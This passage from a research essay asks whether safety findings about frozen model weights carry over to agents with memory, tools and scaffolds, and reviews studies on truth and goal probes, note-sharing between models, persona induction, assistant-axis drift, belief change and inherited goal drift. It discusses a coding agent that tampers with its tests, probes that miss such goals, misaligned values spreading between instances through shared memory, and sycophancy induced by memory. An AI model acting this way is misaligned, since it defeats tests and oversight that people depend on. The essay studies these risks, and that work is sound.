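where a_j,t is the feature's fresh activation at token t and h_j,t is its running state. If no fresh activation arrives, the state halves in about 7 tokens for λ_j = 0.9 and in about 693 tokens for λ_j = 0.999, the highest value allowed. Most features turned out to be fast, with a small number of slow ones that carried context such as the current subject. A related design, *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), found features that stayed active after the text had moved on to an unrelated topic.

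### A bad probe or a change of role

There are two main explanations for the flipped probe. The probe may have always measured something that goes along with truth in short prompts, rather than truth itself. Or it may have measured what the model treats as true, and the model has taken on a role in which different things count as true, with its ordinary knowledge intact.

The first reading has strong support from tests of other probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested existing truth and lie probes on cases where truth conflicts with something else. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options are "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. The score is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On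 Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the existing probes scored below 0.5, and several were close to 0, apparently because they had learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions.

Other probes may track whether a model sticks to its answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answers and kept it fixed as the user pushed back. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose both when the model switched to the correct answer and when it stuck to a wrong one. This evidence is weaker because the pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models.

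Von Klinski and colleagues also built a better probe. They trained it on simple facts and on questions where the prompt demanded the false answer, to separate truth from obedience to the prompt. They then tested it on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, comparing true and false answers under the same character prompt. Its AUROC was 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B and at least 0.900 on all three models tested. The probe could therefore still detect the model's ordinary view of the facts while the model played a character who rejected them.

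This result supports both readings, since it shows that many earlier probes were measuring the wrong thing and that knowledge can survive a change of role. But it doesn't settle what happened in the chakra conversation. Lampinen and colleagues had already tried much the same remedy, adding opposite-day questions, and their probe still flipped. The difference may lie in the length of the conversations or in the subject matter, since von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions with clear factual answers. An obvious next step would be to run their probe on the chakra conversation.

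Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play reading. It fits the swings during the argument, the weak effect of stories, and the partial recovery when the model turned critic. It also explains why who had written the conversation made no difference. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, add some support. They found that prompting models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin changed what the models said but had little effect on truth-probe scores.

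In one sense the knowledge must be intact, because the weights are frozen. Deleting the chakra conversation from C returns P(X | θ, C) to what it was. It is still unclear whether the model represents the ordinary answer somewhere in its activations during the conversation, or could recover it only by starting afresh. A flip in the probe's output is compatible with both possibilities.

### A goal detector calibrated on short prompts

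Suppose researchers train a probe on short prompts to detect whether a coding agent aims to make its tests pass by any means, including tampering with them. They find a low score and release the agent. The score is still low three hundred pages into a session.

If such probes tend to pick up the wrong property, the low score might mean only that the agent is still polite, or still follows formatting instructions. The remedy is to train the probes on data in which the goal sometimes appears without the traits that usually accompany it. Researchers could do much of this work before release, with short prompts, because the fault exists before a long session exposes it.

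Role-play creates a different difficulty. A probe may correctly measure the aims of the model's default character before release, but a session can later draw the agent into a role with other aims, which the earlier result would not describe. Ignoring the role helps a lie detector recover what the model would ordinarily say is true, but it could be a defect in a goal detector, because the current role guides the agent's actions. To follow the role, a goal detector would have to take readings throughout the session and be calibrated on sessions in which the agent's aims change.

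Long inputs can also make probes less accurate for more ordinary reasons. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that those trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. One cause is that averaging over many tokens dilutes a few high scores. If ten tokens score 5 and the other 9,990 score 0, the average is only 0.005. Using the highest score instead of the average helped, and avoided the more than tenfold increase in training costs that came with training on long inputs.

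Detectors can still work in long contexts despite these problems. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a large and varied set of examples, some of them very long. The probes could tell a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. The third premise is thus well supported for detectors fitted to a narrow sample of short prompts, but it is not a general law about activations.

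## Memory and tools outside the model

The fourth premise of the worry is that some of what drives an agent's behaviour is in memory stores and tools outside the model. This could be true of its abilities, its goals or both. Abilities are easier to test, because researchers can remove a memory store or tool and see whether the agent still succeeds.

This test is a type of component swap, in which researchers change one part of a system (the weights, the memory or the tools), keep the rest fixed, and measure how much the results change.

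### How an agent writes and reuses notes

*Learning on the Job* includes such a swap between two models' memories. Its agents work in a simulated bank, where another language model plays the customers. An agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents and then take actions that change a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should. Finding the documents is only part of the difficulty, since the best models on record succeeded only about 40% of the time even with the relevant ones already in the prompt.

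The memory works as follows:

1. The software adds a reminder about the memory to the customer's first message. The agent decides when to search and what to search for.
2. The search returns matching notes. Each note has a title, a rule, and a question that a later agent might ask in the same situation, which is the main thing the search matches against.
3. The notes enter the agent's context. The agent is supposed to follow a verified rule or say why it doesn't apply. It can't save anything during the conversation, so it can't store a mistake that it still believes in.
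4. After the conversation, the agent receives feedback and writes a rule of the form "WHEN the customer wants this and behaves like that, THEN take these actions". If it has seen the correct solution and its rule leaves out a crucial detail, such as a product name, the software rejects the rule.
5. The agent rates the notes it retrieved. The ratings affect later searches, and the memory software merges duplicates and removes notes that have lost their value.

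The researchers compared three conditions. In the baseline, the agent could search the policy documents but kept no notes. In the "experience" condition, it learned only whether it had succeeded, and after a failure it could record only what to avoid. In the "instruction" condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Each agent went through the full set of 97 tasks four times.

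Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts in the baseline, 10.3% with experience and 17.0% with instruction. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with instruction; the researchers skipped its experience condition to save money. The gains built up from round to round, while the baselines stayed flat. With instruction, Mistral solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, and Sonnet went from 26 to 48.

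Most of this improvement was on tasks that the agent had met before. In the first round, both models did about as well as they did without a memory, even though late in the round the store held lessons from most of the other tasks. The researchers think this is because the tasks have little in common. The simulated customers varied their replies, so an agent couldn't replay an old conversation, but the study doesn't show that stored lessons help with a new kind of request. The study also ran each condition only once, its feedback was never wrong, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory software.

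### Each model reads the other's notes

For the swap, the researchers froze the two stores that the models had built with instruction and let each model read the other's store. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Weights | No store | Mistral's store | Sonnet's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 17.0* | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | 31.4 | 39.7* |

An asterisk marks the runs in which the model was still building the store from nothing, which lowers the average. The swapped stores were full from the start, so comparing them with those runs isn't quite fair.

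Each row keeps the weights the same and changes the store. Mistral gained about 22 percentage points from Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet gained about 7 from Mistral's, even though Mistral is much weaker. This part of the ability was therefore transferred in a text file, without any weights. With Sonnet's notes, Mistral did slightly better than Sonnet did without notes, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

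Within each column, the store stays the same and the weights change. Sonnet did better than Mistral with either store, so the notes did not make the two models equal. Mistral never solved 49 tasks alone that Sonnet had solved while building its store. Even with Sonnet's store, Mistral succeeded in only about 31% of its attempts at these tasks. The reverse was true of just seven tasks, and with Mistral's store Sonnet succeeded in 9 of 28 attempts at them. To use the notes, a model has to search at the right moment, recognise the situation and carry out the rule, all of which depend on its weights.

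Some of the transferred knowledge came from the researchers, who had supplied solutions after failures. Both stores contained such solutions, which the models had only turned into rules. An agent's notes can therefore give it an ability that nobody could have found in any model's weights.

Notes don't always transfer so well. *Learning on the Job* cites MemCollab, a study in which a model did worse with another model's memory than with none, because the notes contained habits of the model that wrote them. A weak model may also gain little from good notes, as Haiku 4.5 did from the helper code in Sharma's experiments.

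### A library of skills

*Memento-Skills* stores more than notes. A skill in this system is a folder that contains written instructions, prompts and short programs. The language model, Gemini-3.1-Flash, stays fixed throughout. For each task, the system goes through a loop:

1. A small program called a router picks the skill that best fits the task. If none fits, the system can write a new one.
2. The model carries out the skill.
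3. A second model judges the answer against the correct one, and the system updates the skill's success rate.
4. After a failure, a model reads the record of the attempt, decides which skill was most to blame, and rewrites that skill's files. If the skill's success rate has fallen too low, the system replaces it with a different approach.
5. The system tests the revised skill on a made-up case and restores the old version if the new one fails.

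The researchers ran this loop on training questions and then tested the resulting library on new ones, so these results are better evidence about new problems than the results from the bank. They compared the full system with a version that retrieved skills and collected feedback but never rewrote skills or added new ones.

| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of question | Everyday research with web search and files | Expert questions in eight subjects |
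| Training and test questions | 100 and 65 | 788 and 342 |
| Skills at the start and end | 5 and 41 | 5 and 235 |
| Test accuracy without skill rewriting | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| Test accuracy of the full system | 66.0% | 38.7% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the system often refined a skill on one biology question and reused it on others. The questions on GAIA were so varied that most of the learned skills were never used in the test, which makes the 13.7-point gain on GAIA a little puzzling. The gain amounts to about nine more correct answers out of 65 questions, so chance may account for some of it.

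The comparison measures the effect of rewriting skills, not of the whole library, because the weaker version also had skills to retrieve. The researchers did not give the finished library to another model, so it is unclear how much of the gain would have carried over.

Part of the system was trained. The router is a language model with 0.6 billion weights, which the researchers trained on made-up requests to predict which skill would work. A finding about Gemini's weights would not cover the router. In this case the training made little difference, since in one comparison the system solved 80% of the tasks with the trained router and 79% with the same router before training. But it solved only 50% with simple keyword matching, so the choice of what to load into the context can matter a great deal.

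### The frozen novice

Xu and colleagues object to calling any of this learning. They draw on a well-known study of physics students, in which novices sorted problems by surface features, such as whether they involved an inclined plane, while experts sorted them by the principle needed, such as conservation of energy. Experts have reorganised what they know, rather than just collecting more worked examples. Xu and colleagues argue that an agent with frozen weights can't do this, so it remains a "frozen novice" however many notes it collects.

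Part of this is true by definition. If the weights don't change (θ_t = θ₀), the model without its notes is exactly as good in its thousandth session as in its first. The more interesting part is a theorem about how many examples each kind of system needs.

Suppose the coding agent's employer has k = 100 software components, and a private rule determines what happens when any two of them are combined. There are

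N = k(k − 1)/2 = 4,950

pairs. The agent sees n of these pairs along with the correct results and stores them all. If a question is about a stored pair, it looks up the answer and is always right. For any other pair, it has to work out the answer from the examples it retrieves, and the theorem assumes that its accuracy at this never exceeds some limit ᾱ, which is less than 1. This is the bounded-accuracy assumption. The agent's overall accuracy is then at most

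n/N + (1 − n/N) ᾱ.

If the employer wants an accuracy of 1 − δ, solving for n gives

n ≥ N × (1 − δ − ᾱ) / (1 − ᾱ).

With a target of 90% and ᾱ = 0.5, the agent needs at least 4,950 × 0.4/0.5 = 3,960 stored pairs, which is four fifths of the total. For a fixed ᾱ, this number grows with the square of k.

A system that learns the rule itself can do with far fewer examples. By a standard result in learning theory, a suitable learner needs at most a constant times

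(d log(1/δ) + log(1/β)) / δ

examples to reach the target with probability 1 − β. Here d measures how complicated the set of possible rules is. The number of components doesn't appear, except in so far as more components call for more complicated rules.

Xu and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. The components are numbers, and combining a and b gives

(a × b + c) mod p,

which is the remainder after dividing a × b + c by a prime p. Everyone knows p, but c is secret. Let p = 101, and suppose that combining 7 and 9 gives 80. Since 7 × 9 = 63, c must be 17, and we can now work out every other pair. For instance, 10 and 12 give 137 mod 101 = 36. One example is enough for a learner that knows the form of the rule, whereas an agent that is bad at this arithmetic would have to store most of the pairs.

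### When the theorem says nothing

The lower bound depends heavily on ᾱ. If ᾱ rises to 0.8 in the example with 100 components, the agent needs at least 2,475 stored pairs instead of 3,960. If it reaches 0.9, the target accuracy, the formula gives zero and the theorem sets no minimum. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that anyone applying the theorem has to measure ᾱ for the whole system, including its prompts and any rules it has worked out.

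The assumption can easily fail, even in Xu and colleagues' own arithmetic example. An agent with a Python tool can find c from a single example, save the line "c = 17", and compute every other pair exactly. Its weights haven't changed, but ᾱ is close to 1. The notes in *Learning on the Job* and the skills in *Memento-Skills* are also rules and programs rather than examples. Xu and colleagues accept that a rule or program in the context can generalise perfectly. Their theorem therefore applies to rules that a model can't work out from examples even with its tools, and such rules are probably becoming rarer as models improve.

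The upper bound in the comparison is idealised too. It describes a learner that suits the task, so it does not show that fine-tuning a large language model would do as well. Xu and colleagues cite experiments with mixed results. In one, agents that stored their reflections in weights did better than agents that stored them as text, especially on new types of question. In another, fine-tuning on a few examples generalised about as well as putting them in the prompt. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing budgets.

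Xu and colleagues propose a more decisive experiment. An agent would encounter concepts one at a time over many sessions and then answer questions that combine them. The researchers would compare agents that store examples, store rules, update their weights or use a mixture of these methods, and would test each with and without the relevant note. If agents with frozen weights performed as well on new combinations as those with updated weights, the claim by Xu and colleagues about performance would be false for that domain.

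Even if they are right, that doesn't weaken the worry about earlier findings. A memo is by definition outside the model, so anyone who says an agent's new ability is only a memo accepts the fourth premise for abilities. Findings about the model alone stay true, but the employer has deployed an agent that uses notes.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Tools and scaffolds are harder to assess than notes because a scaffold does many things at once. To measure a scaffold's contribution, researchers keep the model and tasks fixed and change the scaffold, which many of them call a harness.

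Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than which leading model is used. Their figures come from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. On a smaller benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.

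The effect seems to have been larger in the past. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best available agents with models in a very basic scaffold. The advantage of the better scaffolds peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and then seemed to shrink, though the institute wasn't sure whether the trend was real or the benchmark had become too easy. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, but a narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 taken together.

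Most of these comparisons ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. This is a weakness because agents are partly random, and scores from ten runs of the same agent on the same tasks can differ by up to 6 points. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore used repeat runs as a control. They ran seven models in three popular scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Then they counted how many of 45 hard programming tasks changed from solved to unsolved, or the reverse, between two runs.

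| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Changing the scaffold made no more difference than running the same agent again. On a scale where 1 means that two attempts edited exactly the same files, the average overlap was 0.80 for repeat runs, 0.79 after a change of scaffold and 0.74 after a change of model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. The scaffold made a bigger difference to cost. For one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

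*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result. It tested three open-weight models and three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in success, differences between models for 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds for 0.3%.

### Effects that belong to a pairing

Some scaffold effects persisted in the repeat runs, but they depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the easier tasks, probably because Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit and OpenCode doesn't. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

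Zhang and colleagues have a formula that covers such cases. If B(m, h) is the score of model m in scaffold h, the variation in scores splits into three parts:

Var(B) = (variation between models) + (variation between scaffolds) + (interaction).

Suppose model 1 scores 60% in scaffold A and 50% in scaffold B, while model 2 scores 50% in A and 60% in B. The two models have the same average, and so do the two scaffolds, so the scores differ only because of how models and scaffolds are paired. Asking what share of model 1's 60% is due to the scaffold would then make no sense, because the advantage comes from the combination. Training can create such combinations. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another.

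Zhang and colleagues claim that the second and third parts together outweigh the first for comparable models on long tasks. Liu and Han's results are evidence against this for programming, at least with well-built scaffolds, but they may not apply to other work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models rank under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for a benchmark about reproducing scientific results but only 0.15 for one about using websites, with a wide margin of error. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate on a customer-service test ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 depending on the scaffold, but that is a difference of four tasks out of 15, each attempted once.

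None of these studies measures what tools contribute in total, because every scaffold offers some. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well in Claude Code without either the file-editing tools or the command line, but they didn't remove both at once. An agent with neither could still have read the code, but not changed it. Liu and Han also had to cut off the internet, because in early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub. Solutions obtained that way would depend very little on the model's weights.

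In programming, most of the ability seems to come from the model plus a basic set of tools, and the exact design of the scaffold seems to add little. People who study models therefore don't have to start again whenever a company updates its scaffold. This doesn't extend to new tools that give the model a new source of information.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

The scaffold may matter more when many agents work together for days. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had known a proof since 1995, and dozens of copies of Claude rewrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems, with only occasional instructions from a human, such as which theorem to do next.

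The first attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, but they soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. These attempts contributed only about 7% of the substantial lines in the finished proof. The project succeeded after the researchers switched to Prove2Me, a platform for this kind of work, which its developers at DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, describe as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The platform helped in three ways:

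- It kept a graph of all the theorems and their dependencies, which the agents used to decide what to prove next.
- It stored statements separately from proofs, which made checking faster.
- It kept a description of each theorem in ordinary language, so that agents could find and reuse one another's results.

Much of what the agents needed to know was therefore in the graph rather than in Claude's weights. The result's reliability also came from outside the model. Lean checks the proof, so mathematicians don't have to trust the model that wrote it.

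Nobody ran the same agents on the same task with and without Prove2Me under controlled conditions, and the later attempt could build on the earlier ones, so we can't conclude that the platform made the difference. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run two months later, in which a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) puts the time at 30 hours. The second team used a newer model, a different scaffold and many more agents, and any of these could explain the speed. The second run does suggest that a specialised platform isn't essential, as long as the agents have some shared record of their work.

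### Whether the whole system is the thinker

If an agent can't do its job without its notes, one might say that the notes are part of its mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

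They argue from the parity principle, under which something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would count as thinking inside the head. To avoid counting every library book, they add further conditions. Otto's notebook meets them because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts its contents without checking.

An agent's memory meets some of these conditions. The agent in the simulated bank could search its store at any time, but it had to choose to, and its instructions gave the policy documents priority over its notes. It therefore relied on its store somewhat less than Otto relies on his notebook. The store could also serve many agents at once, which would give them overlapping minds. The note that the coding agent saved on Monday meets the conditions better if the scaffold loads it into every session and the agent always acts on it.

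Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject this line of argument, most fully in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008). They say it confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. A mathematician may need a pencil to work, but that doesn't mean the pencil does mathematics. They think real thinking involves states with a meaning of their own, whereas the words in a notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them. Clark replied that he never claimed a notebook could think by itself, only that it can be part of a larger system that does. Adams and Aizawa's criterion is hard to apply to language models, because it is just as controversial whether a model's activations have a meaning of their own.

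Safety researchers don't need to settle whether an agent's notes are part of its mind. If Clark and Chalmers are right that they are, researchers who examine only the weights have missed part of the mind. Those researchers may have examined the whole mind if Adams and Aizawa are right, but they still haven't read the notes the agent uses. On both views, the agent's output is a draw from P(X | θ, C), and C includes the notes. Suppose the agent tampers with its tests in 1% of sessions without a certain note and in 30% with it. Researchers can measure these rates by adding or removing the note while holding the model fixed, and the rates are the same whether we call the note a belief or a piece of equipment.

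## Goals and beliefs that change while the weights do not

Goals are harder to trace than abilities, because different causes can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the coding agent starts to tamper with its tests. It may have read in a note that users only care whether the tests pass, in which case it is still trying to help but is wrong about what helps. It may be imitating a careless programmer, and would stop if the conversation changed. Or it may now aim to pass tests by any means, across sessions. Only the last is a lasting change of goal, and most experiments so far have studied the other two.

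### Why memory might change what an agent pursues

Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that a stored belief can redirect values an agent already has. Herd compares this to a child who may always have cared about animals but becomes a vegetarian only after learning that meat comes from killing them. Developers can't easily forbid an agent this kind of learning, since a belief that never affected what the agent did would hardly be worth storing.

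Herd also expects agents to reflect on their values and save the conclusions. Over time, their values might become more consistent, until further reflection no longer changes them. He calls this process "value crystallization" and thinks its outcome could be good or bad and is hard to predict. His early evidence was anecdotal and included reports of ChatGPT conversations in which a character called Nova claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive.

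Alex Mallen's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, 2025) adds an argument about selection. Many instances (separately running copies) of a model may share one memory. Most values an instance might pick up give it no reason to influence the others, but an instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to write notes that make later instances want the same thing. Such values are therefore the most likely to spread through the memory, even if they are rare at first, and Mallen thinks many of them are dangerous.

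Such notes could be rare enough to escape testing and still appear in ordinary use. Suppose one session in 1,000 produces one, independently of the others. A test of 100 sessions would miss it about 90% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, but at least one would almost certainly appear in 10,000 sessions of ordinary use. Later instances might not act on it, and in 2025 Mallen called the whole risk speculative because nobody had seen a clear example.

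The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* names three routes by which an agent's values could change after release:

- **Generalisation outside the developer's control.** Developers choose training tasks partly to avoid teaching bad habits, but nobody chooses an agent's later work that way. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and an agent might learn something similar from a job that rewards it.
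- **Value systematisation.** An agent that reflects on several values may come to see them as special cases of one simpler value, as utilitarians do when they reduce common-sense morality to maximising welfare. Conflicts between values could trigger this, as could new situations or a change in the agent's view of, say, consciousness.
- **Spread between instances.** This is Mallen's route. It could amplify the other two, because one instance's conclusions would reach all the rest.

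The essay considers all three routes much more serious if the learning is unlimited and unreadable, as it might be if the weights changed. If the weights are frozen and the memory is text, each route has to go through something written down.

### A persona from ten facts

Berczi, Kim and colleagues present evidence in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* that context alone can change a model's apparent values. They put questions and answers about the life of Adolf Hitler into the context of Llama 3.3 70B, without naming him. Each fact was true, harmless and free of political or moral opinion, such as his birth in Austria near the German border. They then asked the model five questions about its identity and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the unrelated answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

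With about six facts, Llama identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53 with five to ten facts, and to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as readily, but its score fell only to between 70 and 80. Llama's score fell less on a broader set of 38 questions, from about 91 to about 74, because many of them gave the persona little to disagree about.

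In a second version, Berczi and colleagues mixed the biographical facts with an equal number of ordinary answers, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace", and put tags around the biographical facts only. When a later question had the tags, the model almost always answered as Hitler. Without the tags, it stayed closer to the usual assistant, so an inspector who asked a few untagged questions mid-session could easily miss the persona. When the researchers moved the tags to the ordinary answers, the pattern reversed.

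Facts about the Terminator or US presidents also produced personas, but lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names did not, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues infer that a persona appears only when the facts point to a character the model already knows well from training.

It is also doubtful whether the model adopts any goals. When a reader tried to repeat the experiment, Llama wrote that someone seemed to be assembling a profile of a person. Berczi and colleagues had seen the same behavior and agreed that the effect is "largely role-play". They put the facts into the context again for every test question. The experiment therefore shows that a short context can produce a persona with bad values, but not that any of those values would remain once the context is gone.

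### How evidence for a persona adds up

The sudden switch after a handful of facts fits a model of persona choice by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a language model as weighing two hypotheses about how to behave: the target persona c and everything else, c′. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading the context x are the odds beforehand times the strength of the evidence:

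p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the context contains N examples of the persona, and someone steers the model towards it with strength m, the log odds L are

L = b + a·m + γ N^(1−α).

Here b is the model's initial leaning, which is negative if training has made the persona unlikely. The number a measures the effect of steering, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each example count for less than the one before. The probability that the model behaves like the persona is 1 / (1 + exp(−L)).

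Take the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering:

| Examples N | Log odds L | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 1 | 73% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% |

The persona takes over when L = 0, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

In the example this gives N* = 4² = 16. Steering with a·m = 1 would lower it to 3² = 9.

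Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using up to 128 examples of how someone such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist would answer yes/no questions. They fitted the four constants to part of the data and predicted the rest. The correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.98, and for the crossover points it was 0.97. Berczi and colleagues found that their results followed the same kind of curve.

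This is good evidence that such shifts are predictable, at least in small models with two clear alternatives. But "belief" here is a term in a statistical model of the answers. The formula would fit equally well whether the system had formed new convictions or had only worked out which role to play.

### Drifting away from the default assistant

Outside the laboratory, few users fill a context with clues to a persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined whether models also leave their usual character in more natural conversations. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found a direction for the default character as follows:

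1. They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role.
2. For each role that the model played convincingly, they averaged its activations over the answers.
3. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers, and subtracted the average of all the roles.

The result is a direction v, the assistant axis. The model is closer to its default character when its activations h have a larger dot product h · v.

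The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. During help with coding and writing, the models stayed near the assistant end. They moved far away from it when a user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. (The conversations that flipped the factuality probes of Lampinen and colleagues were of the second sort.)

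A model can move far from the assistant without taking on bad values. The further an opening role took a model from the assistant, the more likely it was to comply with a harmful request in the next turn, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The roles of angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. An inspector can use the axis to detect that a model has left its default character, but not to identify the new character's values.

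Lu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the model mostly responds to what it has just read rather than moving steadily away from where it started, so the word "drift" doesn't quite fit here either. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. The latest message depends on the earlier conversation, however, so their effects are hard to separate completely.

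### Opinions that follow reading and debate

A model's opinions can also change while its usual character stays the same. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after various activities. In one, two models debated a moral dilemma or whether to answer a risky request. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, and in a third, it did its own research on them. The researchers recorded what the model said and how it chose between actions that each implied a position, such as which of several tools to use.

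The table gives the percentage of cases in which the stated opinion changed, followed by the percentage in which the action did.

| Model | Debate | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

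The results for reading are the most relevant to agents, because nobody was trying to persuade the model. The model's opinions tended to move towards the politics of the text it read. Hiding up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to a question had no consistent effect, so Geng and colleagues think the general framing of a text influences the model more than particular facts do.

Changing one's mind after ten rounds of argument isn't necessarily a fault, and the study by Geng and colleagues did not try to separate good reasons for changing from bad ones. It also measured opinions immediately after each activity, so it doesn't show how long the changes last or whether later reading would undo them.

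Stored memories can have a similar effect on later tasks. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The average failure rate was 19.3% for agents without a memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% for agents that remembered things about the user. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories made agents choose worse tool settings than neutral memories did, in every model tested. Even a small share of biased memories could have nearly the full effect. These agents applied remembered preferences to tasks where they didn't belong, without taking on a new persona. This is close to the first of the three routes.

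### Long runs and inherited goals

Long agent runs are a better test of goals, because the agent has to keep pursuing something. In Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, models from 2024 and 2025 manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, tells the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urge it to cut emissions instead. The researchers measure drift at step t as

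GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total,

where B_goal is the money in stocks that serve the stated goal and B_other is the money in stocks that serve the competing one. An agent with 70% in the first and 30% in the second has a drift of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its stated goal, but the newer models hardly did. Each newer model then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned in writing first did better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. In a harder test, where the goal was supposed to change after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully from GPT-4o-mini's run.

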